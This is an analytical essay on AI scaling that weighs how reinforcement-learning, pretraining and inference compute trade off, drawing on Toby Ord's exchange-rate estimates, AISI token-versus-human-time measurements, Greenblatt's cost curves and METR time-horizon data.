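Ord commented on Epoch AI's post before it was published. In his own public remarks that month, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he didn't address the objections to the data. He suggested that developers might divide compute between pretraining, RL and inference in the ratio 3:1:2, according to how much each improves capability per doubling of compute. These proportions match the relative slopes in his October essay.

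The 3:1:2 ratio changes one of Ord's earlier figures. In the October discussion, he estimated that RL itself, with answer length held fixed, would contribute 20% of future gains. He assumed that developers would add twice as many orders of magnitude of inference compute as of RL compute. If they instead keep the shares constant, as the ratio implies, RL and inference compute grow by the same factor, and RL contributes a third of their combined gains.

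On 16 February, the day Epoch AI published its response, Ord estimated that developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and about tenfold again after that. By his rates, this 100-fold increase would have the same effect as 10 times more inference compute, or four to five times more pretraining compute. He expected at most a small slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027, but acknowledged that engineering improvements and a lot of new computing capacity could make the trend less clear.

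He added that RL training, and to a lesser degree extra inference, mainly improves abilities that have a checkable reward and that developers care enough about to train heavily. As a result, he said, benchmark scores had become a poorer guide to a model's other abilities than they were before reasoning models.

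## Why reinforcement learning may return less per unit of compute

Ord's slopes show how little OpenAI's models gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Earlier that month, he had proposed a cause in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), arguing that RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pretraining does.

### Bits per token

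One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. GPT-4 can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of training text, because it chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, when the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable.

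In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. The last column of the table accounts for the extra compute needed to generate attempts, using 8N FLOPs per token for RL and 6N for pretraining.

| Length of attempt | Most bits per token in RL | Pretraining's advantage per token, at 3 bits | Advantage per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
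| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 3,000 times | 4,000 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 times | 40,000 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 3 million times | 4 million times |

Ord takes 10,000 tokens as typical of RL on mathematics when OpenAI trained o1. He guesses a million for the longer software tasks that o3 could complete about half the time.

An attempt yields a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90%, the result is more predictable and yields 0.47 bits on average. At 1% or 99%, it yields 0.08 bits.

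These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

The number of bits a model receives in training is a poor measure of how much its score will improve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. The run made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in all, so the rewards for correct answers carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides as much in 1.8 million tokens. Yet R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

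According to Ord, RL succeeds despite providing so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. Some evidence fits this. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. However, fine-tuning the same two models on written solutions, which provide a signal at every token, generally damaged a wider range of other abilities, so a dense signal doesn't guarantee breadth either.

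### Why a constant inefficiency only shifts the curve

Ord's October essay on RL scaling linked the shallow slope to this lack of information. In the online discussion, Jacob, the reader who offered a more optimistic exponent, pointed out a mathematical problem with the link. Suppose that RL needs F times more compute than pretraining for the same learning, and that F never changes. If pretraining gains *b* points per tenfold increase in compute C, the score under RL is

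score = starting score + *b* × log(C/F) = starting score − *b* × log F + *b* × log C.

F appears only in the constant term, so it shifts the RL line without changing its slope. With *b* = 15 and F = 10,000, the line is 60 points lower at any given compute, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same height, but each tenfold increase still adds 15 points. An inefficiency makes the line shallower only if the inefficiency grows during training.

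Ord accepted this. He replied that he had meant a qualitative connection between two large effects, and that the information argument was not quite the right kind of argument to explain the slope.

Jacob suggested three ways in which RL's inefficiency could grow. First, as a model's success rate approaches 100%, each result provides less information, although pretraining has a similar problem and harder tasks can fix it. Second, the model can overfit to its training tasks, so further practice improves its test performance less and less, though better and more varied tasks would reduce this. Third, attempts get longer, which Jacob thought was clearly a disadvantage for RL.

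### How longer attempts flatten the slope

Let n be the number of attempts so far, and suppose that the length of each new attempt grows in proportion to n^k. Adding up the lengths gives a total number of tokens, and so a total compute C, proportional to n^(k+1). Turning this around,

n ∝ C^(1/(k+1)).

If the score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in attempts, it rises by only *b*/(k+1) points for every tenfold increase in compute. If attempts stay the same length, k is 0 and the slope stays at *b*. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, k is 1 and the slope halves, because 100 times as much compute produces only 10 times as many attempts.

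Ord's example was R1-Zero. He read from DeepSeek's chart that the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. He described this as one extra token per attempt, but the chart counts training steps, each containing 512 attempts, so the growth is one extra token per 512 attempts. The derivation still holds because the number of attempts per step is constant.

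However, the slope doesn't halve at first, because the attempts start at 500 tokens rather than zero. On Ord's reading, the first 80 steps took about 22 million tokens, the first 800 about 380 million and the first 8,000 about 19 billion. The first tenfold increase in steps therefore multiplied compute by 17, which divides the slope by 1.2, and the second multiplied it by 51, which divides the slope by 1.7. The divisor approaches 2 only when the added length is much greater than the original 500 tokens.

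The derivation also accounts for the extra compute that longer attempts use, but not for how they help the model solve problems. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the average length and the score jumped. A developer could keep attempts short to preserve the slope, as Jacob noted, but would give up some of this gain. Jacob added that developers have less reason to keep attempts short while good training tasks are scarcer than compute.

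Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining. Even a full halving would explain only a factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.5 unexplained. It would explain Jacob's guess of 1.5 to 2, and he thought RL could come even closer to pretraining if attempts stay the same length. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the o1 slope comes from longer attempts, because the company did not publish how its attempts lengthened.

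### What changed the slope and the ceiling in experiments

Khatri and colleagues ran the best controlled test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of RL experiments. They limited the length of attempts in each run, which removes much of the growth that Jacob's explanation depends on. They fitted their S-curve, with its ceiling A, midpoint M and steepness B, to each run. At the midpoint, a curve that starts at a score of R rises by about 0.58 × B × (A − R) per tenfold increase in compute, so a higher ceiling also makes the slope steeper.

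| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, attempts up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same model, attempts up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Same model, 2,048 attempts per step instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Allowing longer attempts moved the midpoint to the right by a factor of 4.4 and left the steepness almost unchanged. Jacob's argument predicts a similar sideways shift when attempts are longer from the start instead of growing throughout training. The shift is larger than the 2.3-fold increase in the length limit, so extra tokens per attempt probably don't account for all of it. Longer attempts also raised the ceiling, and the run that used them eventually overtook the one with shorter attempts.

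*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives indirect support. It studied how the best model size grows with training compute. In a toy task based on images of handwritten digits, making the task longer mostly changed the coefficient of this relationship, not its exponent. On logarithmic axes, a change in the coefficient again shifts the curve sideways or vertically, though this curve shows model size rather than score.

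Khatri and colleagues also tested many details of the training recipe, some of which changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, because the chips generating attempts and the chips updating the model had been calculating slightly different probabilities. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised it, consistent with the point that predictable results carry little information. Other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. One was to keep the generating chips running during model updates, which reduced idle time. That gain would have looked smaller if the researchers had measured compute in FLOPs instead of GPU-hours.

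ScaleRL combines the best design choices, and reversing any one of them barely changed its performance ceiling. This makes it hard to attribute a slope to one component and complicates Epoch AI's point that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's method. Besides having a smaller slope, the GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts hit the length limit.

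The return on RL compute also depends on the subject. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, the steepness was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. If the total gains were similar, a tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as many points in programming as in mathematics. An exchange rate based only on AIME would not reflect this difference, even if the recipe were identical.

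The return on RL compute also depends on the starting model, so an exchange rate should account for it. Shen and colleagues found in chess that models improve faster during RL when they have been pretrained on more text. They saw the same pattern in mathematics when they applied RL to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

Results from classic RL, in which programs learn games or control tasks without language, suggest that some training environments may have no reliable scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward was too uneven to extrapolate. Scores on a variant of the Elo scale extrapolated well, but the study still argues against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

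### Long tasks with one reward at the end

The bits-per-token table assumes that a longer attempt is no less likely to succeed. But if a task has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, it completes them all with probability p^n, which falls as n grows. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, the useful signal in each update, relative to random noise, shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Averaging over k attempts reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, so the number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows as (1/p)^n.

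With p = 0.9, a 10-step task succeeds 35% of the time, a 50-step task 0.5%, and a 100-step task 0.003%. The 100-step task needs about 194 times as many attempts per success as the 50-step task, and each attempt is twice as long, so it uses nearly 400 times as many tokens.

Real models can do worse than this formula predicts. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school-level word problems into chains, so that each answer became an input to the next problem. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 20%. Keeping track of earlier results seems to be a separate skill that single problems don't teach.

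Very low success rates also hinder GRPO and similar methods, which compare each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the group fails, the comparison provides no training signal. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16.

A developer can make the groups larger, but this helps only up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide RL compute between attempts per problem, problems per step and the number of steps. With larger budgets, making more attempts per problem worked better. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most one time in 16, the extra attempts helped it find rare successes. On easy problems, they mainly made it more reliable. The best number of attempts eventually levelled off as the budget grew, and did so earlier on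 the hard problems. Making 2,048 attempts per problem did not improve on 512.

### Earlier feedback and shorter tasks first

Fu and colleagues tested a way to reward partial progress. They listed the intermediate results in a known solution, such as the lemmas in a proof, and rewarded the model for each one it reached. Reaching the final answer by any route earned full credit, so the model could not earn more by collecting intermediate results instead of finishing.

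They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems of three lengths, using 400 million tokens for each method.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Whether each part is logically correct | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress through the solution | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

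Rewarding progress had no advantage on the shortest problems, but at 16 steps the model hardly learned without it. Rewarding logical correctness did not help, probably because a model can write many correct statements without getting closer to the answer. Early feedback therefore has to measure progress, which here required a reference solution and a second AI model to compare each attempt with it. The token count leaves out the second model's compute. Developers also can't supply a reference solution for an unsolved problem.

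Some methods provide even denser feedback. In *SRPO* (2026), the model reflects on its attempt, then uses that reflection to act as its own teacher and provide a signal at every token. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is up to 10,000 times as many signals as a single final reward. The reported gain is much smaller, with methods of this kind reducing the number of training updates by a factor of 10 to 100. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes a similar theoretical case for written comments, which can teach a model even when it almost never succeeds.

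Motwani and colleagues kept the single final reward and changed the order of the tasks instead. Training only on chains of five problems did not improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on a random mixture of lengths with the same compute. Training on single problems, then pairs, and so on up to five raised the success rate on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. After each stage, the model could solve the next stage's tasks often enough to learn from them. In their theoretical analysis, this ordering avoids the exponential growth in attempts, much as step-by-step rewards do. The final success rate was still low, and the chains used problems that the model could mostly solve separately.

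A developer can thus avoid the exponential growth in compute by always choosing tasks that the model completes about half the time, but a task that takes ten times as many tokens still takes ten times as much compute per bit of reward. Developers move to longer tasks as their models improve, and this continual lengthening lowers the slope of the curve, whereas a one-time increase in length would only shift the curve to the right. In software, tests of individual components can offset much of this by providing feedback along the way. A month-long research project may have no reliable check until it ends, so a slope measured on AIME problems probably overestimates the gains from more RL compute on such work.

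## How the tokens a task needs grow with its length

A longer task also needs more inference, however well developers have trained the model. To write a 16,000-line program, a model has to output every line, which takes about 160,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, even if it plans nothing, tests nothing and makes no mistakes. Better training can reduce the planning and the failed attempts, but it can't bring the total below that.

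The equal-performance curve therefore stops at some minimum amount of inference, as it did in Hex at a search of a single position. Only tokens above that minimum can substitute for training. If models use more tokens because they now do longer tasks, a forecaster who converts the whole increase into training compute will overestimate how much training the tokens replaced.

### Tokens against human time

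The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how this minimum grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of AISI's own, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. For each task, the researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and plotted it against the time a skilled human needs. The runs came from 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the cybersecurity tasks. The points roughly follow a power law,

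tokens ∝ (human time)^*b*,

with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that is ten times longer takes between five and ten times as many tokens. Because even the cheapest runs follow this pattern, AISI thinks that the work itself sets the minimum, and not just wasteful use of tokens.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These grow much faster than the power law. Even with an exponent of 1, if a one-minute task needed 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would need 300,000 and a 40-hour week of work would need 12 million. A thousandfold increase at each step implies an exponent between 1.7 and 1.9. AISI doesn't reconcile the round figures with the power law and describes the analysis behind them as forthcoming.

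One of AISI's other results fits the power law better. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, which is consistent with an hour-long task needing millions of tokens and longer tasks needing roughly proportionally more.

The way researchers count tokens may explain some of the mismatch. In AISI's companion paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million. The total grows with the square of the number of steps until the software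 replaces the older text with a summary, which in this study happened at 130,000 tokens. Rereading takes far fewer than 2N FLOPs per token when the system has stored its earlier calculations, so these totals can't be used directly in the FLOP formulas.

The points scatter widely around the trend, which AISI has tested only on software and cybersecurity tasks. The data include only tasks that some model solved. Models are most likely to run out of budget on the longest tasks, so the tasks that need the most tokens may be missing, which would make the growth look too slow. But long tasks also have fewer successful runs from which to pick the one that used the fewest tokens, which would make the growth look too fast.

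### Why the score rises smoothly with tokens

If the minimum number of tokens a task needs grows with its length, the average score across tasks can rise linearly with the logarithm of tokens. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found this linear trend for whole sets of agent tasks in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, but within a single task, a model's successful runs took similar numbers of tokens. A larger budget therefore barely raises the chance of solving a task until it reaches roughly that number, and the average rises smoothly because different tasks need different amounts.

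Suppose that the lengths of the tasks in a test are spread evenly over L orders of magnitude. If tokens grow as (human time)^*b*, ten times more tokens let the model attempt tasks 1/*b* orders of magnitude longer, which adds

100/(*b* × L) points.

With *b* = 1 and tasks from one minute to about a week (L = 3.4), the slope is 29 points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is close to the slope of 30 on the AIME, but the cause is different. If the longer tasks can't fit into a smaller budget, no amount of training would gain those 29 points without the extra tokens, yet the ratio-of-slopes formula would still give a finite amount of training as the equivalent.

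The AIME largely avoids this issue because its 15 problems take three hours in total, or about 12 minutes each. Ord's rate of 10,000 for 100 therefore mostly describes how much a model gains by using more tokens on problems of similar length. It doesn't show how many tokens a week-long task needs, or whether RL could replace them.

### Measurements outside AISI

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2025 that as problems get harder, the time machines need grows faster than the time humans need. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing programs. For each problem, they compared the number of tokens a model generated per correct answer, including tokens from failed attempts, with the average time of the five fastest human solvers.

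The exponent was below 1 for 20 of 25 model configurations, the opposite of what Gowers expected. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times longer needed only 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. All five configurations with exponents above 1 used more elaborate agent software, and some of those estimates are based on very few problems.

These fits include only problems that a model solved at least half the time. When Holmes and Schmitt also included problems with a success rate between 25% and 50%, GPT-5.4's exponent rose to 0.75. When they kept only problems with a success rate of at least 75%, it fell to 0.51. The number of tokens needed seems to grow slowly with task length when a model solves the problems reliably, and faster as the problems approach the limit of what it can solve.

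*Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relationship. It estimates how hard a question models can answer without a chain of thought, measuring difficulty in both human time and reasoning tokens. A tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of 1.2. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan whenever it succeeded, regardless of the plan's length. Its token use therefore grew in proportion to task length, though length here is measured in steps rather than human time.

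### Larger tasks or more effort per task

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research based an argument about progress on this proportionality. His *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more inference than they used to. They do larger tasks, for which a human would also charge more, and they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. He thinks only an increase in relative cost should count as inference scaling.

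Greenblatt describes this with a curve of budget against time horizon on logarithmic axes. The human curve is a straight line, because twice the wages pay for a task twice as long. He expects a model's curve to start roughly parallel to the human one, with cost growing in proportion to task length, and then to flatten as each further gain in horizon needs more and more compute. A better model does the same work for somewhat less money and, more importantly, its curve stays straight up to longer tasks.

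He says his plots use invented data, so they show what he expects and are not evidence for it. He also guesses how flat the curve gets. Where answers are easy to check, he thinks doubling the time horizon may take 8 times as much compute. Compute would then grow as the cube of task length, and compute per human hour would quadruple each time the task length doubled.

### Who gets the credit for an eight-hour task

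Suppose an old model can do one-hour tasks, and a new model with ten times more training compute can do eight-hour tasks, using eight times as many tokens on them. Greenblatt would credit the gain to the better model, which here means training, and none of it to inference scaling, because a human would also cost eight times as much for an eight-hour task and the cost relative to a human is therefore constant. Comparing only tokens and task length, which both grew eightfold, would naively attribute the whole gain to inference.

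Attributing the whole improvement to either inference or training doesn't give a usable exchange rate. If it all came from inference, no amount of extra training could match using eight times as many tokens. The extra tokens would be worth no training if the improvement all came from training. A usable rate requires knowing how well the old model would perform with eight times as many tokens. The table assumes that the effects of training and inference multiply.

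| Old model's horizon with 8 times more tokens | Gain from inference | Gain from training | 8 times more tokens are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (training gets all the credit) | None | 8 times | No extra training |
| 2 hours (Greenblatt's guess) | 2 times | 4 times | 3.2 times more training |
| 4 hours | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times more training |
| 8 hours (the naive reading) | 8 times | None | More than any amount of training |

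In the two-hour row, ten times more training multiplies the horizon by 4, so doubling the horizon takes about 3.2 times more training or eight times more tokens. If the old model's horizon were four hours instead of two, the same increase in tokens would match 100 times more training. A modest error in the old model's horizon can therefore greatly change the exchange rate.

The effects of more training and more tokens may not multiply at all. Perhaps the old model can't do an eight-hour task with any number of tokens, and the new model can't do one with only as many tokens as a one-hour task needs. A developer who adds only tokens or only training then gains nothing on the eight-hour task. If the developer adds one and then the other, the second appears to produce the whole improvement, although both were necessary.

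The size of the minimum also depends on AISI's exponent. If the exponent is 1.0, a task eight times as long needs eight times as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the task needs only 4.3 times as many, and a model that uses eight times as many tokens uses 1.9 times as many as the extra length requires.

### Ord's hourly costs

Two months before Greenblatt's post, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that longer time horizons partly reflect unsustainable spending. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the hours a human would need, and called the result the hourly cost. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, models can do longer tasks but become less competitive with human workers.

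Ord took METR's chart of time horizon against dollars spent and marked two points on each model's curve: the sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply beyond the sweet spot, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 at the start of its plateau and $350 an hour for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points.

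Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and METR's estimates of the prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high. Some agents also submitted their answers only when the budget had nearly run out, which made their performance at smaller budgets look worse than it was.

Price errors matter less for comparisons within one model, and here Ord's readings come close to Greenblatt's guess. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks took humans 2.7 times as long but cost about 25 times as much. At that rate, doubling the horizon multiplies the cost by nearly ten, compared with Greenblatt's factor of eight.

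Greenblatt and Ord therefore agree that the curve for a single model flattens, but they disagree about how much of the progress between models came from spending further along the flat part. Greenblatt suspects that in 2025, better models mostly extended the straight part of the curve, although he thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

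### Does cost grow faster than the time horizon?

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a test that compares how fast inference costs double with how fast time horizons double. AISI estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about sixfold growth a year. At that pace, Ord's hourly cost would rise only if the cost of a task at the limit of the best model's ability grew more than sixfold a year. Larger budgets can't explain the growth AISI measured, because AISI gave every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

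Over the longer run, token use has grown faster than time horizons. Ord estimates that tokens per task rose about 100,000-fold in seven years, while horizons went from a few seconds with GPT-2 to a few hours, an increase of several thousandfold. Models also became about 4,000 times larger, so inference FLOPs per task grew even faster. However, GPT-2 could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, so much of this growth came from models gaining the ability to work at length, which was a one-off change.

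Total spending on agents doesn't show how the tokens a task needs grow with its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours also rose, from 13% in March to 35% in October. But researchers may simply be giving agents more tasks, so the cost per task could have risen or fallen.

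Cunningham, a researcher at METR, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that agents can generally either do a task for less than a human would charge or not do it at all. If few tasks lie in between, spending up to the human cost would add little to the horizon, so high spending may not explain much of the progress. Cunningham's claim is a broad judgement, and Ord's figure for o3 is a counterexample if the price is correct.

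METR has since measured human and AI costs on one problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. In its note on expenditure horizons, METR (2026) estimated the human cost of a 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500, based partly on interviews with two contributors. It then ran AI agents on the same problem with budgets of more than $10,000. Any advantage the agents had over humans ended at about $3,000 of spending or less. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, unlike the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

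So the newer models stayed competitive with humans up to a larger budget, as we would expect from Greenblatt's picture. The result is weaker evidence about tokens, because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs.

### Programs that take people weeks

The MirrorCode benchmark provides newer evidence about much longer tasks. Epoch AI and METR built it from 25 existing programs, which an AI agent has to recreate without seeing the source code. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output on every test, including tests the agent never saw.

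According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, just short of the strict standard. Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model cost about $0.40 to $3 per hour of human work, near the bottom of the range Ord found for the sweet spots of earlier models on much shorter tasks.

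GPT-5 needed about $240 for a two-hour task at the edge of its ability. For almost the same amount, Opus 4.7 did work that would take a person at least 40 times as long. Horizons grew far faster than cost in this comparison, which favours Greenblatt's view for well-specified software. However, it isn't a controlled test, because gotree is one successful example and the GPT-5 figure describes a model on the flat part of its curve.

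AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not. At the rate for *The Last Ones*, 1.5 million tokens per human hour, a billion tokens would cover about 17 weeks of human work, so budgets of this size are consistent with token use growing roughly in proportion to task length. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. In an earlier run on one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days at a cost of $2,600.

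More tokens don't guarantee success. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Opus 4.7 first in June, with 56% of tasks solved. Models may also have seen some of the original programs during pretraining, which would make the tasks easier and reduce the tokens needed. Epoch AI found that models solved several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results. The agents could also compare their work against a working copy of the program at every stage, which few week-long projects allow.

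## Why the exchange rate changes on the hardest tasks

When a model can do a task reliably, the tokens it needs grow roughly in proportion to the task's length. A model that usually fails also uses compute on failed attempts, and the number of these can grow exponentially as tasks get longer. Better training reduces the failures. An exchange rate measured on tasks that two models can both usually do may therefore greatly understate how much inference compute better training saves on tasks that the weaker model almost never completes.

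### The ceiling objection

A reader raised a version of this problem with Ord, saying that the purpose of RL is to reach scores that no amount of inference could reach before. Ord took his rate from the part of the inference curve where the score is still rising, and in that range extra inference does add more than extra RL. But a developer has little reason to do more RL for a score that an existing model can already reach by using more inference. The reader's example was that GPT-5 with a huge amount of inference is far better than GPT-4 with a huge amount, so the two curves are not approaching the same maximum score.

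The reader suggested checking the rate against Grok 4, which probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than an earlier version of the model. By Ord's rate, that earlier version should match Grok 4 if it gets 100 times more inference compute. Ord didn't give a prediction for this case in his reply. He repeated that the newly possible tasks still need far more tokens, so most of RL's benefit comes with a higher cost per use.

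By the end of the exchange, Ord and the reader mostly agreed about the mechanism but not about its consequences. The reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, and customers to pay more for longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that consumers would. Many pay about $1 a day for AI, and he thought $10 was about the most they would pay in the near future, although some industrial users might accept prices 100 or 1,000 times higher. Neither had measured how far the ceiling rises with each tenfold increase in RL, and the reader admitted that the size of the effect was unclear. If the effect is small, the reader's objection does not refute Ord's pessimism about RL.

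### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the rate can depend on the size of the task. Suppose that a task has n steps and that a model's chance of completing it in one attempt is

p = exp(−n/s),

where s is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this form for a chain of independent steps in which a single failure ruins the attempt. With s = 10, the model fails at roughly one step in ten.

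Suppose better training halves the failures per step, which doubles s to 20. If a perfect checker recognises the first correct attempt, each model needs 1/p attempts on average.

| Steps in the task | Attempts, s = 10 | Attempts, s = 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 148 | 148 |
| 200 | 485 million | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The ratio is exp(n/20), where n is the number of steps in the task. The improvement in training is the same in every row, but the factor by which attempts must increase to match it grows exponentially with n. A forecaster who measured the rate on 20-step tasks and applied it to 200-step tasks would be wrong by a factor of about 8,000.

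The weaker model has no true ceiling here, because it would eventually succeed, but in practice its curve would look flat. After a million attempts at a 200-step task, it would have only a 0.2% chance of having solved the task, while the better model would almost certainly have solved it.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed the same formula for real agents, measuring task length by human working time instead of steps. He showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human explained METR's results on research-engineering tasks fairly well. Under this formula, a model's time horizon is its half-life, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and about 0.1% of the time on tasks ten times as long.

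Under this model, matching an AI model with twice the horizon takes 2^(m/2) times as many attempts, where m is the task's length divided by the weaker AI model's horizon. That is 4 times as many attempts when m is 4, 32 times as many when m is 10, and about 1,000 times as many when m is 20.

Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the METR data:

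p = exp(−(n/s)^k).

If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. METR's own log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (n/s)^β), fits slightly better still. The choice of curve greatly changes the toy model's results. The table below shows how many times higher the success rate becomes when better training doubles s from 10 to 20.

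| Curve | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

These ratios compare average success rates, which give the number of attempts needed only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model. In that case, the lower rows would nearly remove the problem. But if a model does some two-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, extra attempts help with very few of them, however slowly the average success rate falls with task length.

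The same mixture can also produce the curves that changed Ord's mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise even if the failure rate is constant within every task, as long as it differs between tasks. Ord had noted in a footnote to the half-life essay that averaging could have this effect. So a horizon curve can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work.

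Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs at a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. In Zhao's model, it would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant within each task.

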